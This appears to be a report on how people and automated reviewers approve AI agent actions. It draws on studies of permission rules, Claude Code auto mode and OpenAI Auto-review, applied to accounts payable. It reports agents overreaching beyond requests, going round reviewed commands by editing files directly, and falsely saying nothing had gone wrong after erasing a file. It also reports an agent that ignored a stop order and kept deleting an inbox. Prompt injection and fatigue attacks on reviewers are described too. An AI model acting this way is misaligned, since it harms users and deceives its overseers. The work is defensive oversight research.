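With a standing rule, a person decides in advance whether a system may take a whole class of actions, must not take them, or must ask each time. This should spare people repeated questions without leaving the decision to a machine. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Yan described each requested action in plain language because earlier research cited in the paper had found that phone users may overlook or misunderstand permissions.

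Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Eleven were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went further than anyone had asked. Yan calls these "overreach".

One group was asked to approve every action. In the second group, a language model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and each person decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, people in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

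| | Approved every action | Software screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the software-screened group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

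The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participants, who set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". As a result, 199 of the 245 cases of overreach in this group came back to the participants as requests, and they approved 133 of them.

That is an approval rate of 67%, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. At the 40% rate, the rule-writers would have stopped about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the people without rules did. So the "allow" rules weren't the problem. They let through only 15 of the 148 cases that ran.

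Yan's data don't show why people who had written rules said yes more often. Part of the reason may be that the stricter participants had chosen "never", so only the more permissive ones received requests. But this can't explain the whole difference. For reading private messages, 17 people with rules approved the request and two had allowed it in advance. Even if everyone who chose "never" would have refused, 19 of 35 (54%) allowed it, compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt that they had already dealt with the risk.

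Choosing "ask" can be reasonable. Three of the four categories included both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have let unwanted actions through. In the fourth category, private data, every action was overreach, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask", without knowing what requests would follow.

Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people only for the group with rules. Among the 94 people in the original sample, the gap from approving every action was 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But only 16 of those 94 had written rules. The study also lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Some of the overreach was harmless enough that a person might reasonably have wanted it.

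Sending people fewer requests may not help them stop more overreach. Members of the software-screened group answered ten requests instead of 18, and seven of the ten were overreach, so unwanted actions were common. They still stopped no more overreach than the people who saw every request. Even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and a finance office with 300 a day has more to gain from a cut.

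### Placing checks in a long task

Some requests concern one step of a longer task, and an approver who finds a mistake late may have to undo several steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put the checks so that the whole task takes the least time.

They first watched eight people use three commercial agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the start until they found the first error. They told the agent how to fix it and then waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

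The model turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. If step *m* is the first wrong one, the expected time to finish the task is:

time to check j + P(steps i + 1 to j are all right) × best time from j + sum over m of P(first error is at m) × (time to find the error + time to correct it + time to redo steps m to j + best time from m − 1)

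There is always a check at the end, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards. For each step, it tries every possible position for the next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. Each step can have its own estimated chance of error, and a company can update those estimates as it learns how reliable the agent is.

In a simplified example, an agent does a ten-step task in which each step takes 20 seconds and has a 90% chance of being right. With a check only at the end, the agent redoes 4.1 steps on average. Adding a check after step five reduces that to 2.6. (Both figures ignore new mistakes in the redone steps.) The extra check saves about 30 seconds of rework, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

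Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made people slightly slower.

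Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, which favours frequent checks. If each step in the ten-step example were right 99.9% of the time, the check after step five would save only half a second. An algorithm that counts only time would drop that check, even if a step could send $48,000 to a fraudster. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

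Their model also assumes that a person who checks the work always notices an error. In their first study, people missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. If a step can't be undone, a check after it comes too late. The schedule is useful for work that a company can redo, such as matching invoices to orders, but the approval for a payment has to come before the money leaves.

### Ways to ask less

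The simplest way to cut requests is to narrow the trigger. Suppose the company asks only about new bank accounts and unusually large sums, and this leaves 30 proposals a day that contain 80% of the harmful ones. A careful review of all 30 takes about 17 minutes. At a detection rate of 75.8%, the approver stops 61% of all harmful proposals, more than she would by looking quickly at all 300. Harm is also less rare among the proposals she sees, at 1 in 125, though the low-prevalence effect was still strong at about that rate in the laboratory. But the other 20% of harmful proposals never reach her, and a fraudster who learns what triggers a request can avoid it.

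The agent could also ask for approval of a whole plan, such as paying the 40 invoices due this week into the accounts already on file. This replaces 40 requests with one, and the approver can judge whether the work as a whole makes sense. But she approves the plan before the agent reads that afternoon's email from the fraudster. The agent may also depart from the plan without reporting it. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. For example, it reported choosing 4 July but had selected 9 July. Plan approval is therefore safe only if the payment system compares each payment with the plan and stops any that differ.

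Batching groups all the requests together, so the approver isn't interrupted all day. She can also spot patterns she would miss in single requests, such as two suppliers with the same account number. But the payments wait longer. If proposals arrive evenly and she reviews them every four hours, the average wait is two hours, which costs $150 a day for 300 proposals at $0.25 an hour each. Hourly batches cost about $38 a day. Large batches may also be harder to review, since people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment spent 38% less time on each check when they had only the latest steps to consider. An "approve all" button would also let her approve a batch of 300 proposals without deciding on each one.

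An agent doesn't have to ask about most of its work if it works in a sandbox, an environment that keeps its actions away from the real systems. It could match invoices and correct records in a copy of the ledger, and a person would review only the changes it proposed to the real one. This works well for preparation, which makes up most of the steps. The agent would still have to ask before paying, because a payment has to take effect outside the sandbox. An approver who sees only the final result may also miss a mistake that an earlier step would have revealed.

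Standing rules reduce requests only if they decide some cases without asking a person. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals for the same recipient and offer to allow that recipient in future, while still asking about new ones. In accounts payable, one rule might allow payments of up to $5,000 to a regular supplier if the invoice matches its order and the account hasn't changed for a year. Another might forbid the agent to change bank details based only on an email. The company gives up case-by-case judgement on everything these rules cover, including invoices from a regular supplier who starts billing for work that nobody did.

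Narrow rules also take effort to write, and the Claude Code figures suggest that people who are tired of prompts write broad ones. The company would do better to set the rules when nobody is waiting for a payment, and to require a second person to agree before anyone widens them.

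## Letting software answer the routine requests

Standing rules cover only the cases someone thought of in advance. A company can use them to sort an agent's proposals into those it always refuses, those it always allows, and the rest, which need judgement. In Huang and Zhou's version, the refusal rules override the allow rules, and a person judges the rest. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can now have an automatic reviewer judge those proposals first.

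In accounts payable, an automatic reviewer would judge the proposals that the rules don't cover, and the human approver would see only those the software couldn't settle.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software decides whether an action may run:

1. Rules that refuse an action, or that require a person's approval for it, apply before the automatic reviewer does, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.
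2. An allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. The user's own narrow allow rules also apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as a rule that allows anything run through Python.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, because the developer can inspect and undo them later.
4. A fast filter checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It is a language model that gives a one-word answer, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
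5. If the filter flags an action, the same model takes a slower second look and reasons through the case before it decides.
6. If the second look also ends in a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends.

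The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It removes the files and pages because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse with the full record. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

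The drawback is that if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it. An accounts-payable reviewer built this way couldn't be fooled by the fraudster's email, but it would have no way to compare the new account number with the supplier's old letters.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on its employees' real actions and on made-up attempts to leak data:

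| | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 made-up attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flags, but also about 11% of the overreaching ones. A company that cares more about missed harm than about interruptions could reasonably use the filter alone.

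The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, and the software may miss a larger share of that harm.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. The reviewer treated the request as permission, though the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

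An accounts-payable manager might write "make sure Hansen gets paid today", and the agent might replace Hansen's bank details so that the payment goes through. The manager agreed to the payment but not to the new account. Such cases are probably common. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents built on various models consistently overstepped when instructions left the target or scope unclear.

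### What a person would see

Suppose these error rates held in accounts payable, where one proposal in 1,000 is harmful. Of every 10,000 proposals, the software would flag about 8 of the 10 harmful ones (83%) and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones (0.4%). About 17% of those 48 flags would be for harmful proposals.

Auto mode returns blocked actions to the agent, but the company could send them to the approver instead. At 300 proposals a day, she would get one or two blocked actions, and about 17% of them would be real problems, compared with 0.1% of all proposals. The higher rate should weaken the low-prevalence effect, and she would have time to phone the supplier about every blocked action.

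She should make the call. If she only reads the flagged proposals carefully and stops 75.8% of the harmful ones among them, the gate stops 63% of the harm, compared with 83% if the company refused everything flagged. A person who can release flagged proposals can lower the detection rate but can't raise it. She adds value by releasing the 40 harmless proposals while still stopping the harmful ones.

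At the costs used earlier, 10,000 proposals with no gate cost $20,000. If the rested approver reads everything, the total is about $17,900, including her time and false refusals. If software flags proposals and each flag leads to a $5 phone call, the total is about $3,600, plus the cost of running the software. Nearly all of the $3,600 comes from the 1.7 harmful proposals that the software doesn't flag.

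These calculations use error rates from programmers' work, which are unlikely to apply exactly to invoices. The 17% figure also depends on how common harmful proposals are. If only one proposal in 10,000 were harmful, about 2% of the flags would be correct, and the approver might soon start approving flagged proposals without checking them.

### Changes since March 2026

Auto mode began as a research preview for users on Anthropic's Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, and in an update dated 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings file can't turn it on, so the project's author can't use that file to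 decide how another user's agent is supervised.

The reviewer has changed too. It never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. Before the agent uploads code, it now receives information on whether the destination is public or private, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, on what work is at risk. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.257 the reviewer also blocks requests for the host computer's credentials until someone has named the identity that the task should use.

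Some of these changes followed a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted made-up attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These results are good evidence of improvement, but they don't update the 17% figure, because deliberate attacks differ from an eager agent's overreach.

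Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 attacks that tried to hijack agents through what they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Codex's automatic reviewer made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

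### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied harm in ordinary work, which its study of paid testers couldn't measure because it used a planted command. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as severe if it scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live database. The agent caused severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

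These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in either mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto mode sessions, 63 sessions per million would be severely harmful with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would have the higher rate if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones, but Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates.

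Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do riskier work. Broad allow rules still apply in manual mode, so in some of those sessions nobody may have seen the harmful action before it ran. The result is still encouraging for auto mode as a replacement for permission prompts as people actually use them, but it provides little evidence of how auto mode compares with a careful approver who has no such rules.

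False blocks alone could explain another figure in the same post, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer is useful. Gusto, a payroll company, found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a block. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

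Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, and its automatic reviewer reviews only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. With manual approval, people would have had to answer the other 720 requests. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

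The reviewer is a second Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it receives the working agent's visible messages and the results of that agent's actions, and it can look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It could therefore find out where job abc123 came from, but planted text can also reach it. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, Codex interrupts the working agent.

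Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of made-up cases of overreach and 99.3% of made-up attempts to hijack the agent to run hostile code or leak data. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% isn't quite a false refusal rate, because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

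Neither company's miss rate shows whose reviewer is better. OpenAI made up its cases of overreach, while Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions.

### Harm the reviewer can't see

Independent tests have produced worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target or scope isn't. For example, the agent has to cancel a user's old jobs when similarly named ones belong to other people. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones.

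Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it, and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

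Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the commands missing from their simulated systems pushed the agent towards editing files. They also tested one model in April, before Anthropic's later changes. The unreviewed route is still a weakness, and an accounts-payable agent could have a similar one. If the company reviews payments but lets the agent edit the supplier list without review, the agent can redirect a payment without proposing an unusual one.

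A reviewer can read the whole action and still not know what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a standard command for clearing out old build files. It deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because it runs a script that differs between the two. They built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

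Making the reviewer more suspicious didn't solve this. One reviewer that saw the full conversation but not the command's effects cut harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues ran each command in a sandbox first, gave the reviewer a short report of what had changed, and undid the command if the reviewer blocked it. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. When they replaced Claude Code's own reviewer with this method, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

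The tested version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. The comparison of reviewers with and without the report is more convincing because nothing else in the set-up changed. In accounts payable, a trial run would work for a change to the supplier list but not for a payment.

Adding a person won't necessarily fill these gaps. A reviewer who reads the same command as the software has the same blind spot. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, stopped very few of the dangerous commands that the software allowed. To make a second check useful, a company should base it on different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

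### Setting requests by the reviewer's capacity

An automatic reviewer has to decide how many cases to pass to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) proposes basing that number on how many the person can review well, rather than passing on every doubtful case. In the paper's model, the person makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions.

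Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them risky or ambiguous, which a language model had scored for risk. Sending too few to the person lets the software's mistakes through, while sending too many wears her out:

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to send her | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
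| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, a policy that sends the person 88% of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sends her 26% resists the attack until about 100 harmless actions.

In accounts payable, an approver with a capacity of 25 who gets all 300 proposals would stop about 32% of the harmful ones. If the company sent her only the 30 riskiest, and these contained 80% of the harmful ones, she would stop about 79% of all the harmful proposals.

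All of these results come from simulation. Turan didn't measure anyone's fatigue, and the advantage of asking less follows from his assumption that people tire in this way. Real approvers also make mistakes when fresh, as the testers did. To examine whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky, Turan used three language-model personas instead of people, and they agreed only moderately. He also excludes work such as detecting bank fraud, where the correct answer eventually becomes known and a company can measure whether the person or the software does better. An accounts payable department would do better to find its approver's capacity by testing her at different workloads than to copy the 64%.

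### Who answers for what the software allows

When a person overrides an automatic reviewer, it is fairly clear who made the decision. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, though the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. In Claude Code, a user who wants an action that auto mode never approves has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Responsibility is much less clear when the software allows a harmful payment. The approver never saw it, and whoever configured the software didn't choose it. The company should record which rule or version of the software let each action through, and name one person who is responsible for those settings. Otherwise people may blame the approver for a decision she had no chance to make.

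Some actions should go to a person whatever the software concludes. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It gave similar advice in August, even after reporting that the software had outperformed its testers. The advice is consistent with that result, because software can review requests better than a hurried person and still miss too much when a single mistake could do serious damage.

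In the earlier example, one in 50 payments to a newly changed account was fraudulent, at a typical cost of $48,000. If the software misses 17% of these frauds, each payment it allows still carries an expected loss of about $167, while a phone call costs $5. The company should therefore write a rule that sends every changed account to the approver before the automatic reviewer can decide.

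## Showing the approver the action and holding the system to it

A rule that sends every changed account to the approver helps only if she can tell from her screen what the payment will do and the system then makes exactly the payment she saw. Many approval prompts for AI agents fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

### Prompts that nobody could judge

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission to run "cargo build", a routine command that turns source code into a working program. The project relies on outside code that an attacker has tampered with, so the build also reads the developer's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and changes her command-line settings. The prompt shows only the build command, so she can't tell from it that the build will do these other things.

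*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and the rest describe a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause damage. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A request to run a set-up script, for example, looks harmless, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

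The agent often couldn't have supplied the missing information. Where the reports describe its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to post about disasters than about uneventful sessions. But the reports do show that even a careful approver would make the wrong decision on some prompts.

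A prompt can also describe an action accurately but hide the harm when it depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the approver has to know both what went into the file and what the user had forbidden.

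Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. The 48,000-euro payment to the fraudster is closer to a cumulative violation. The supplier is real and the sum matches the order, so the approver needs to know that the account number came from an email that arrived the same morning.

### Four displays compared

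Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters with 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the proposals broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- the same prompt with the exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- those details plus the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's steps in time order
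- the same facts as in the third display, but with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated in a short summary above the buttons

In the invoice example, the volunteer read in the summary that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

| Display | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
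|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw the organised display approved unsafe proposals 31 percentage points less often than those who saw the short description, but approved harmless ones only six points less often, so they weren't simply refusing more of everything.

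Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it was associated with a further 7.9-point drop in unsafe approvals after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so the organised display may not have prevented any. It probably did save about five seconds per decision. It didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because a short summary can't explain a long chain. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such proposals whether they saw the log or the organised display.

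The earlier examples of the rested approver and the careful review use the rates from the first and last rows. At the costs in those examples, the four displays yield net gains of 21, 24, 8 and 26 cents per proposal. The organised display catches far more fraud than the short description, but its extra reading time and false refusals offset nearly all of that benefit on an average proposal.

The result is very different for risky proposals. If the approver sees only 30 a day, of which 1 in 125 is harmful, the net gain per proposal is $10.88 with the organised display and $6.51 with the short description, a difference of about $33,000 a year. A company should therefore build the organised display first for changed accounts and large sums.

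These calculations probably overstate how well every display would work, because half the proposals shown to the volunteers contained a violation, compared with one in 1,000 for the approver, or one in 125 after sorting. The study also had only 20 people per display, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

### What belongs on the screen

The organised display follows four principles, which apply easily to the 48,000-euro payment. The first is to quote the original instruction, such as "pay approved invoices into the accounts on file". The approver can then compare the payment with what the company asked for instead of relying on memory.

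The approver should see the exact action: the payee, the full account number, the amount and the date. These details should come from the payment system, not from the agent's summary. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people rarely noticed when someone used a compromised agent to deceive them.

The third is to state the combined effect. For this payment, the screen might read: "This account number first appeared in an email at 9:12 today. The last 14 payments to this supplier went to a different account." Neither fact is alarming by itself, but together they are a good reason to phone the supplier.

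The fourth is to link each claim to the email and the earlier payments so the approver can check it, and to show gaps in the evidence. If nobody has confirmed the account by phone, the screen should show the confirmation as missing instead of leaving out the line.

The statement of the effect can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built software that records what the agent does and traces which data went into which file. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. An approver who has learned to rely on a clear summary may well accept a mistaken one, which would be a new source of automation bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this by giving reviewers wrong summaries.

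A prompt could also show whether the company can undo the action and how. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests this after interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others about their use of AI agents. Practitioners treated deleting a file they could restore very differently from making a permanent change. For a payment, the screen might show that the company can cancel it until six o'clock and after that would have to ask the bank to recover the money.

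### Making people judge first

Even a good display shows the approver the agent's answer before she has thought of her own. One remedy is to delay that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such a delay with 199 people who looked at photos of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

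Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They had to make their own choice first and could then revise it, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The figures below are for picking the ingredient to replace when the AI system was wrong:

| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
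|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Had to think first | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI suggestion | – | 49% |

Making people think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost when they saw a wrong suggestion. The three designs for doing this didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay.

Over all the questions, people who had to think first picked the right ingredient about as often as those who didn't have to (57% and 56%). Those who didn't have to did much worse when the AI system was wrong, so they must have done better when it was right, by roughly five percentage points.

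Suppose these changes carried over to accounts payable, with detection 19 points higher, false refusals five points higher and a 30-second delay. For an average proposal, the company would prevent another $0.38 of losses at a cost of $0.75, made up of $0.25 for false refusals and $0.50 for the approver's time. For each of the 30 riskiest proposals a day, it would prevent about $3.04 of losses at the same cost. Forced reflection is therefore worthwhile for changed accounts but not for ordinary invoices, where it would also add two and a half hours to the approver's day.

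When a supplier's account has changed, the screen could hide the account number the agent gave until the approver has typed in the one from the supplier's contract. The software could then compare the two, so she doesn't have to spot a difference by eye.

The company shouldn't choose the design by asking approvers which one they like. In the experiment, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong.

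### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Experiments have often found that explanations don't help people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people have little reason to use them.

They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, that route went through a wall.

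The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze that size is hard, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much easier. Explanations reduced mistakes more when they were easier to check, and a highlighted line was easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for correct answers.

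In accounts payable, an approver who reads the agent's reasons for treating an account as genuine would have to investigate the payment herself to know whether they are true. If she instead sees the account number from the signed contract beside the one in the proposed payment, she can compare them in seconds.

Explanations had an advantage in the maze experiments because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. A fraudulent payment can come with an explanation that has no visible flaw. The number in the proposal may match the number in the email because the fraudster wrote the email. The approver needs to check the number against a source the fraudster couldn't change.

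People don't always look for such evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. An approver could likewise spend ten minutes checking the invoice, the order and the delivery note without learning anything about the account. The screen should name a check that would verify the account, such as phoning the supplier on the number in the contract.

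### Traces that raise confidence

Many agents also show a trace, a record of their steps and the stated reasons for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, each with 12 participants, to study how people use traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

One task in the first experiment was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The estimate was in the trace, but participants found it long and repetitive to read.

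The second experiment tried three ways of summarising the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who missed errors often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This suggests that a flowchart might mislead by showing a process that looks reasonable even though one step went wrong.

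In their third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared it with the ordinary display. With the linked checklist, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 for the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. People were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6.

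The checklist's green ticks may have contributed, because a requirement was ticked whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. An approver who sees a tick beside "bank details verified" is less likely to phone the supplier. A tick should therefore appear only if the payment system or a person did the check, and the screen should show who or what did it.

### Enforcing the gate outside the agent

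A good display is useless if the agent can act without showing it to the approver. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

The researcher relied on an instruction that the agent had to interpret and choose to follow. Evidently no gate between the agent and the mailbox blocked deletions she hadn't approved. Agents failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 of the 290 reports of file misuse. In 38 of these, the agent ignored the instruction. In 28, some of which are also among the 38, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the agent when software shortened a long session. A more obedient model wouldn't solve the second problem, because the instruction would still be missing from its text.

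The gate should therefore be in software that the agent can't change. Yan built a prototype of such a gate as a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The proxy compares each request with the user's rules and forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. In accounts payable, the payment system can act as the gate by letting only the approver's login release a payment.

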